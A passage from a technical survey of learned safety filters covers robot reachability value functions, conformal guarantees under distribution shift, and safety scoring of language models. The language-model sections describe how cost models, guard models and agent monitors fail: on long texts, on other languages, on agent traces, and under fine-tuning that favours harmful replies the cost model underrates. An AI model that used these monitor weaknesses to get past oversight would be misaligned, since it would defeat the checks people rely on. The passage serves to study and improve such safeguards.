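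Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues extended the approach to unknown dynamics in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017). Their method uses a Gaussian process to predict the next state with a margin of error. It also uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure of the distance from a resting position. The method checks that this function decreases at every point on a grid of states, by enough to cover the gaps between the points. In simulation, the method improved a neural network's control of a pendulum without letting the pendulum fall in the process.

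These guarantees are the strongest in this section because they hold with high probability for every state in the certified region at once. They also require the most knowledge. A grid with ten points along each axis has 100 points for two state variables and $10^{27}$ for a robot with 27. Even the larger grid would be too coarse. With points one length unit apart, the middle of a cell is 0.7 units from the nearest point in two dimensions and 2.6 units in 27, well beyond the 0.83 above.

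A limit on how fast danger changes with the input is harder to apply to camera images, because a shadow can change thousands of pixels without affecting the danger, while a small obstacle that does affect it may change only a few. No moderate limit holds for contact, where a tiny difference in a push can decide whether a block topples.

### Testing a finished value function

Engineers can also leave the value function as it is and measure how often it is wrong. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, draw $N$ random states from those that the value function accepts and simulate the fallback policy from each. If $k$ of these runs fail, they look for an unsafe share $\epsilon$ that satisfies

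$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\frac{N!}{j!\,(N-j)!}\,(1-\epsilon)^{N-j}\,\epsilon^{j}\ \le\ \beta$$

The left-hand side is the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer failures if the true unsafe share were $\epsilon$. With no failures in 1,000 runs and $\beta=0.05$, $\epsilon\approx0.3\%$, so the engineers can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of the accepted states are unsafe. With five failures, the bound is about 1%. Lin and Bansal proved that conformal prediction gives the same formula.

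The test works for any value function, however it was trained. In the main example, three simulated cars must avoid each other. The system has nine state variables, too many for an exact solution on a grid. Of 3,684,118 sampled states, 731 led to a collision, so with 90% confidence at least 99.979% of the accepted states are safe. An earlier version of the test could approve only regions with no failures. Tolerating a few failures enlarged the approved region from 56% to 81% of the state space, while the guaranteed safe share fell only from 99.999% to 99.974%.

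The test exposed a poor value function for a rocket that had to land while avoiding two forbidden zones. No threshold gave a region that was 99.99% safe. After Lin and Bansal retrained the network on simulated outcomes, they could approve 19% of the state space.

If too many accepted states fail, the remedy is to raise the threshold. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) does this with a correction $\delta$, so that at most a chosen share of states with a learned value above $\delta$ are unsafe. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) subtracts $\delta$ from the value function. This leaves the function's slope unchanged, so a fallback policy that follows the slope takes over sooner but still steers the same way in each state, even if that is towards a wall.

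The guarantee limits the share of accepted states that are unsafe, but a policy doesn't visit accepted states evenly, so the coverage ratio applies here too. If at most 0.021% of accepted states are unsafe and a reward-seeking policy enters the unsafe ones 1,000 times as often as a random sample would, the share of unsafe visits can reach 21%. The guarantee also requires a correct simulator that can start from any state, which is easy to provide for three model cars and hard for a filter that works on encoded camera images.

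The meaning of a bound also depends on which cases the share refers to. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026), which is about who should receive a medical or social treatment, caps the probability that a new person is both treated and harmed. Jin and Egami point out that treating a random 10% of people would satisfy a 10% cap even if the treatment harmed everyone treated. Similarly, if a filter accepted 10% of proposed actions under a 5% cap on the probability that an action is both accepted and unsafe, half of the accepted actions could be unsafe. Lin and Bansal's bound avoids this problem because it counts only accepted states.

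When the dynamics are unknown, a conformal test can bound the errors of a learned dynamics model. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses such bounds to check whether a system is likely to stay safe for a fixed number of steps. The guarantee is based on error bounds for the dynamics model alone and covers only those steps.

*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) adds that a conformal set has the chosen probability of containing a future outcome but need not resemble the full set of possible outcomes. The fried egg flips 10% of the time, so a set that contains only good landings has 90% coverage, but a filter that relied on this set would treat flipping as impossible.

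### What "similar to the calibration data" excludes

Conformal guarantees, including those for the thresholds that detect unfamiliar inputs, assume that the scores are exchangeable. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, define this to mean that the scores' joint distribution stays the same when they are reordered. If someone shuffled the new run in with the calibration runs, it should be impossible to tell from the scores which run was new.

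Worn brakes, a new task and a retrained policy each violate this condition. The successive steps of a single run also violate it, so researchers tend to count a whole run as one case.

Turning on the filter can break exchangeability between calibration and deployment errors, even if the critic and the environment stay the same. Suppose the critic's error is below 0.2 on the open road and about 1 near an obstacle. Engineers collect calibration runs with the filter off and take one random moment from each. The car is near an obstacle in 2% of these moments, so the threshold that 5% of the errors exceed is below 0.2. With the filter on, a car whose policy keeps pushing forward stays just in front of the obstacle instead of hitting it, perhaps for 40% of the time. The error then exceeds the threshold in at least 40% of moments instead of 5%.

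Recalibrating with the filter on gives a higher threshold, but the higher threshold changes the filter, which changes the data. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, in which every policy update violates exchangeability. Adaptive conformal inference does not assume exchangeability, but its guarantee holds only as a long-run average.

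### Allowing for a limited shift

A compromise is to assume that the new conditions differ from the calibration data by at most a known amount. The nine calibration runs described earlier gave a threshold of 0.31 for a false-alarm rate of 20%. If the change in conditions can raise each score by at most 0.05, a threshold of 0.36 still keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 20%.

If up to a tenth of the new runs could instead be entirely different, with scores of any size, the threshold must be 0.48. Familiar runs then exceed it at most 10% of the time, and the different runs add at most another 10%. If a fifth could be entirely different, they would use up the whole 20%, and no threshold would be high enough.

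Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, apply this idea to a car that must predict the movements of others. They assume that an observable quantity, such as traffic density, determines how conditions have changed. A generative model produces artificial prediction errors for the currently observed value, and these replace the old calibration data. Because the artificial errors also don't exactly match the real ones, the method adds an allowance $\Delta(r)$ to the threshold, where $r$ is the assumed maximum distance between the artificial and real distributions.

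In simulation, a car had to pass two moving obstacles in a corridor, in ten environments increasingly different from the original. The target was 90% coverage. With the original calibration data, a car that planned once without correcting its plan often broke the safety limit. Using fresh artificial data without the allowance also led to violations. With the allowance, the car stayed almost perfectly safe and met the target in all ten environments, including five the generative model had not seen in training. Replanning at every step prevented many collisions even where coverage was poor, so the collision figures alone understate how often the predictions were wrong.

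The difficulty is knowing $r$, which Rahaman and colleagues say is impossible without prior knowledge. They estimate it from a few runs under the new conditions, or from the most similar conditions on record. Neither estimate would help much the first time a car drives on an icy road.

If $r$ is right, the guarantee is fairly strong, because it holds with 90% probability for all steps of a trip and all obstacles at once. But it covers only the predictions about other road users. The proof assumes that the car's dynamics are known and that a safe plan always exists. It also excludes obstacles that react to the car, which Rahaman and colleagues name as future work.

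### When the safety margin changes the data

Cherenson and Panagou address the distribution shift that a safety rule itself causes. Their robots work in teams, and each class of robot has a safety margin that allows for errors in its models. A larger margin makes a robot keep further from obstacles, which changes its path, its teammates' paths and the errors they all encounter.

The method alternates between missions and small changes to the margin. Suppose the current margin is $m_{\text{old}}$, and $q$ is the error threshold calibrated on missions with that margin. If changing the margin by one unit can raise the errors by at most $\kappa$, the next margin $m$ must satisfy

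$$m\ \ge\ q+\kappa\,|m-m_{\text{old}}|$$

If the old margin is 1.5 and the calibrated threshold is 0.5, ordinary conformal prediction would reduce the margin to 0.5 at once. With $\kappa=0.3$, the lowest margin allowed is 0.73. With $\kappa=9.4$, it is 1.40, so the robots can remove only a tenth of the excess per round. If no margin satisfies the condition, they return to a cautious starting margin, and the proof relies on that margin being large enough.

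In one test, 24 simulated robots in four teams, half flying and half on the ground, had to hold a formation while avoiding obstacles. Each round used 300 missions, and the target was for at least 90% of new missions to stay within the margins. The method met this target for both flying and ground robots over ten rounds while the margins shrank. A version with $\kappa=0$, which ignores the margin's effect on the data, fell below the target after its first update, and more robots collided.

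The guarantee applies per mission and per class of robot. In the formation test, one of the three ground robots in a team could exceed its margin without the mission counting as a miss. The method also allows for an unlucky set of calibration missions. With 300 missions, the ordinary rule for 90% coverage would use the 271st-lowest score. Cherenson and Panagou use the 278th-lowest, which gives 90% confidence that the margin covers at least 90% of new missions. The margin again covers only one component, the error in the predicted acceleration, so a collision can still have other causes, such as motors too weak for the evasive action.

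The guarantee depends on $\kappa$. For a task in which six drones share a load, Cherenson and Panagou derived values of 0.11 and 0.32 from the equations of motion, and all the changes they measured stayed below these limits. For the formation task, they state values of 9.4 and 10.3 without deriving them.

A similar limit would be hard to find for a filter that switches between a task policy and a fallback policy. With a margin of 0.50, the filter may let a car pass an obstacle on the left, and with 0.51 it may stop the car and send it round the right-hand side, where the critic has no data. Changing the margin by 0.01 can then change the error by any amount, so no useful value of $\kappa$ exists.

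## Learned safety scores that constrain language models

The same problem arises when the policy is a language model. The state is the conversation so far, and the action is the next reply or a tool call, such as a command to delete a file. A learned score of the action's harmfulness replaces the safety critic. The score is learned from examples that people or other models have labelled, and it can be wrong about text unlike those examples.

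### A cost model learned from comparisons

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) brought constrained policies to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgements of its replies. Crowdworkers labelled each reply as harmful or harmless, using 14 categories of harm. They also compared replies to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harm. The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harm comparisons and labels.

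The cost model $C(x,y)$ reads a prompt $x$ and a finished reply $y$ and returns one number, which should be positive for a harmful reply and negative for a harmless one. If $y_1$ is the more harmful of two replies, training minimises

$$-\ln\sigma\big(C(x,y_1)-C(x,y_2)\big)-\ln\sigma\big(s_1C(x,y_1)\big)-\ln\sigma\big(s_2C(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a number into a probability, and $s$ is 1 for a reply labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The comparison term puts the costs in the right order, and the label terms place zero at the boundary between harmful and harmless. A cost of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance that the reply is harmful, and a cost of −3 to about 5%.

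Fine-tuning then maximises the reward while keeping the average cost below a limit, which was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the later two. Dai and colleagues would have preferred to limit the cost of every reply, but that is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. A limit on the average allows some harmful replies. If 95 replies have a cost of −4 and five have a cost of 10, the average is −3.3, which is within the limit of −3.

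A Lagrange multiplier sets the weight on cost, and training adjusts the multiplier using the cost model's average estimate. Estimates that are too low can weaken the penalty when it should grow, as with a robot's cost critic.

The cost model learns from labels for finished replies rather than by bootstrapping, so its errors can't spread through its training targets. But fine-tuning still favours helpful replies whose cost the cost model underestimates, just as a robot's training favours high-reward actions that the safety critic wrongly rates as safe.

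### What three rounds of labelling revealed

Dai and colleagues ran this procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. In each round, the latest language model wrote new replies, crowdworkers labelled them, and the researchers retrained the cost model. After the first round, the language model handled most of the original safety prompts well, so its replies to them contained few new examples of harm, just as a robot that rarely falls provides few examples of falling. The researchers therefore wrote prompts that exposed the model's remaining weaknesses and added them to the data.

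Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's replies to the evaluation prompts harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. Meanwhile, the cost model's accuracy in classifying replies fell from 95.62% in the first round to 84.54% in the second and 85.88% in the third, so its error rate more than tripled.

Each figure apparently comes from that round's own test data, so the figures don't show how the first cost model would have done on the second model's replies, which would directly test coverage. They suggest that the later data was harder, even for a cost model trained on it. One likely reason is that some later replies mixed a refusal with harmful details, and such replies are harder to classify than plain refusals or plainly harmful replies. The first cost model would presumably have done even worse on them.

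A cost model this inaccurate can't replace human labels for measuring how often a fairly safe language model gives harmful replies. If it misclassified 14% of both harmful and harmless replies from the final model, it would flag about 16% of all replies, and only about 13% of those would be harmful. The human labels have limits too, since crowdworkers agreed with each other on safety only 66.53% of the time.

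### A confidence limit on the average cost

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a statistical test to this scheme. They set aside some prompts, let the finished model answer them, and have the cost model score the answers. The model passes if

$$\bar C+\frac{t\,S}{\sqrt m}\le\tau$$

where $\bar C$ is the average cost, $S$ the standard deviation of the costs, $m$ the number of prompts, $\tau$ the limit, and $t$ a number that depends on the required confidence. With 4,000 prompts, a standard deviation of 3 and 90% confidence, the average must be at least 0.06 below the limit. With 100 prompts, it must be 0.39 below. If the model fails, the method returns no model at all.

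Chittepu and colleagues make the limit stricter in training than in the test by enlarging the safety allowance. Training compares many versions of the model on the same data, so the version that looks best may have scored low partly by luck. With batches of 64 replies and the same standard deviation, their formula requires the average score to be about 2.1 below the limit during training.

In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, the method never returned a model that broke the limit. The trials used resampled versions of the same data; if they had been independent, this result would give 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 9.5%. Every model also passed the safety test, so the trials don't show whether the test would detect a model that broke the limit. In a separate experiment with one run at each of five increasingly strict limits, the method met all five and Safe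 RLHF met the three most lenient.

The guarantee covers only new prompts that resemble those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues note that prompts can change after release, for example when harmful requests that used to be rare become common. The guarantee also covers harm only as the cost model scores it. If the cost model gives −3 to some kind of harmful reply, and fine-tuning has made such replies common, a larger test would only increase confidence in the wrong answer.

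Chittepu and colleagues dropped the label terms from the cost model's loss and kept only the comparisons. Adding 5 to every cost would leave that loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't set the boundary between harmful and harmless replies at zero. An average cost below the limit of zero therefore doesn't show that people would call most of the replies harmless.

A more informative comparison used GPT-4 instead of the cost model to judge replies to 100 new prompts. GPT-4 found the new method's reply less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, which suggests a real but modest improvement.

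Later methods change the form of the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, which constrains the whole cost distribution instead of the average. This could stop many harmless replies from offsetting a few very harmful ones, but it wouldn't correct a cost the model has underestimated.

### New languages and subjects

Developers also use guard models, which are separate language models that label a prompt or reply as safe or unsafe. A guard model can work as a safety filter, usually with a refusal as its fallback.

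Guards trained on English often do worse in other languages, as *MrGuard* (2025) reports for Aegis-2.0 and WildGuard. Translating everything into English first only partly solves the problem. *X-Guard* (2025) did this for 132 languages, and its guard was right about 70% of the time.

Broader training data largely removes the gap, at least for the languages tested. In *IndicGuard* (2026), a guard trained on English and ten Indian languages had an F1 score of 0.891 on English prompts and averaged 0.879 across the Indian languages. (F1 combines missed harm and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) *CultureGuard* (2025) found that a guard performed about as well on languages missing from its training data as on those included. Most of the benefit came from going from two training languages to four.

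Results for new subjects vary more. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) trained a guard on web agents' activity in four domains and tested it on a fifth, repeating this with each of the five domains held out in turn. Accuracy fell only from about 93% to 90.8%. But when *Poly-Guard* (2025) compared 19 existing guards across eight domains, each was strong in some and weak in others.

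The largest drop was in a public competition, where a safety classifier scored 0.834 on validation data but 0.448 on test data with a different distribution (*Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, 2026). The team scored higher, at 0.66, by splitting the task into whether the request was harmful and whether the model had refused it. Answering those questions apparently depended less on details peculiar to the training data.

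### Long texts

Guards learn mostly from short texts, but people now give language models long documents, and the models write thousands of words of reasoning. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, placed short labelled texts among harmless Wikipedia passages and varied the total length. They tested 15 guards, counting strict and lenient settings separately:

| Guard | Harmful texts detected, 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words | Safe texts accepted, 32,768 words |
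|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84% | 81% | 69% | 80% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 88% | 80% | 33% | 95% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86% | 14% | 0.1% | 57% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41% | 7% | 0% | 100% |
| Average of all 15 | 73% | 44% | 23% | 88% |

Most of the errors were false-safe. At the greatest length, ShieldGemma labeled every input safe, much like a critic whose output approaches a constant safe value far from its training data. WildGuard also produced unreadable outputs 40% of the time at that length, and these counted as errors.

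Length alone explains only part of the decline. Average detection fell from 85% to 68% when Chen and colleagues filled the whole text with copies of the harmful passage, but from 76% to 25% when they used harmless filler. In six guards they examined more closely, the harmful passage received a third to a fifth as much of the model's attention in the longest texts as in the shortest.

A simple remedy is to split a long text into pieces and check each one, because the pieces are again like the guard's training data. With settings chosen by text length, splitting improved the six guards' average result by 22% across five benchmarks. It won't help when each piece is harmless by itself and only the combination does harm, which is common when a language model acts as an agent.

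### From chat to computer use

An agent reads files, runs commands and calls other programs, often over many steps. Guards built for chat usually judge only the last message, but *AgentDoG* (2026) points out that the unsafe step may come earlier and the last message may look fine.

Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *BraveGuard*, measured the effect on records of the agent OpenClaw doing computer tasks. When OpenClaw ran on the language model GPT-5.5, seven existing guards had an average accuracy of 38.79%. The two AgentDoG guards, which were designed for agents, detected about 60% of the unsafe runs. The other five detected about 4% on average, so they labeled nearly every run safe.

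Feng and colleagues then trained three guards on full records of agent runs. They collected published descriptions of new risks, turned them into tasks, let OpenClaw attempt them, and labelled the results. They used the guards' mistakes on held-out runs to choose which tasks to create next. Average accuracy rose to 82.38%, and the new guards detected 91% of unsafe runs.

The gain in detection is large, but the accuracy figure overstates how well the new guards work. The reported rates imply that about 74% of the test runs were unsafe, so a guard that flagged every run as unsafe would have been 74% accurate. They also imply that the new guards wrongly flagged about 42% of the safe runs. The training and test runs also came from the same agent program, so the results don't show how well the guards would work with another one.

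### Value functions for language-model agents

A guard that evaluates a run only after it has finished can't prevent harm during that run. *ToolSafe* (2026) checks each tool call before the agent carries it out. *SafetyDrift* (2026) tries to predict violations several steps ahead, based on how much data the agent has exposed, which tools it has used and whether its actions can be undone.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, went further and trained a safety value function together with a fallback policy. Their method, ReGuard, defines failure by outcomes instead of wording. For a shopping agent, the safety margin is the user's budget minus the total in the cart. The value function uses nearly the same equation as the robot filters described earlier, but its input is a written description of the situation.

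In the main test, a language model steered a simulated car past obstacles by choosing left, right or straight ahead. ReGuard's fallback policy, a fine-tuned model with one billion parameters, reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version that received the car's exact position instead of a description succeeded in 85.2%. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, succeeded in 39.5%.

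ReGuard's errors were mostly unsafe actions that it judged safe. It rejected only 1% of the actions from which the best available policy could have recovered, but it accepted 44% of the actions after which its own fallback policy failed. Pandya and colleagues conclude that ReGuard overestimates the fallback policy's ability to recover. One would expect this from a value function whose training target assumes the best next action will be taken.

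Pandya and colleagues also trained an ordinary guard for the same task that learned to predict only whether the next step would cause a crash. Pairing this guard with a good fallback policy hardly improved the success rate, because the guard intervened when it was too late to steer away. ReGuard improved the success rate for all the language models tested as drivers, although it had been trained with only the smallest. This is encouraging evidence that ReGuard transfers to new policies, but all the models drove in the same simulator.

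In the much smaller shopping test, ReGuard kept seven of eight carts within budget, compared with five for the same model before training and seven for GPT-4o. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a simulator with reliable safety outcomes, which many agent tasks lack.

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies a value function within a single reply. After each token (a word or part of a word), the function uses the language model's internal state to predict whether the text will become offensive if the model continues. For Llama 2 7B, the version trained with a Bellman equation flagged 98% of the offensive replies and 25% of the inoffensive ones. It also performed well on two sets of prompts not used in training.

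These results have the same weakness as the high-confidence test. An offensive-language classifier trained on about 58 million tweets produced the training labels and also scored the test. The results therefore measure how well the value function predicts that classifier's labels, and dangerous advice in polite language could count as safe.

When the predicted margin is too low, the method tries random changes to the internal code and keeps the one with the highest estimated safety. This search can find codes that ordinary text never produces and for which the value function has no training data. Depending on the language model, the method made 54% to 85% of the offensive replies inoffensive, but its replies fitted their prompts less well than those from two older methods. One reply asked readers to imagine being a "5000mm snowstorm", which contains nothing that a classifier of offensive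 language is meant to reject.

### Which remedies have carried over from robotics

Safe RLHF penalizes the language model for moving far from a reference model, which in each round is the model from the end of the previous round. Most of the replies that crowdworkers label also come from that model, so the penalty keeps the new model's replies close to the text that the cost model has learned from.

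*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann and Ishida, 2025) corrects for the remaining drift without new labels. The method retrains the reward model with more weight on old replies that the new language model is more likely to write. If a kind of reply makes up 2% of the labelled data and 20% of the new model's output, it would count ten times as much. This improved the final models for summarising and chat. The same correction could be applied to a cost model, but it can't help with a kind of reply that is missing from the old data.

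Other work also tries to detect likely errors. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains a second model to predict when a guard is wrong and tests it on unseen datasets. Versions given examples in their prompt predicted the guard's correctness 10 to 26 percentage points more accurately than assuming the guard was always right. The benefit was smaller for guards that were already accurate. *DreamGuard* (2026) uses a latent world model to score an agent's next action and puts the action on hold if the evidence is too uncertain, much as a robot can stop when its ensemble disagrees.

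Language model methods have adopted only part of the pessimism of conservative critics, which learn to assign higher costs to unfamiliar actions. Chittepu and colleagues add a single margin to the average cost of all replies, but neither their cost model nor that of Dai and colleagues is trained to assign higher costs to unfamiliar replies. The value functions of Pandya and colleagues and of Karnik and Bansal also lack such a penalty.

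None of these four methods adjusts its safety estimate based on errors observed during use. This would be difficult for chat, because any harm from a reply usually happens later, where the system can't observe it. An agent often receives the result of an action at once, such as a new cart total or a changed file, so it could compare that result with a prediction, as a robot does with its camera images.
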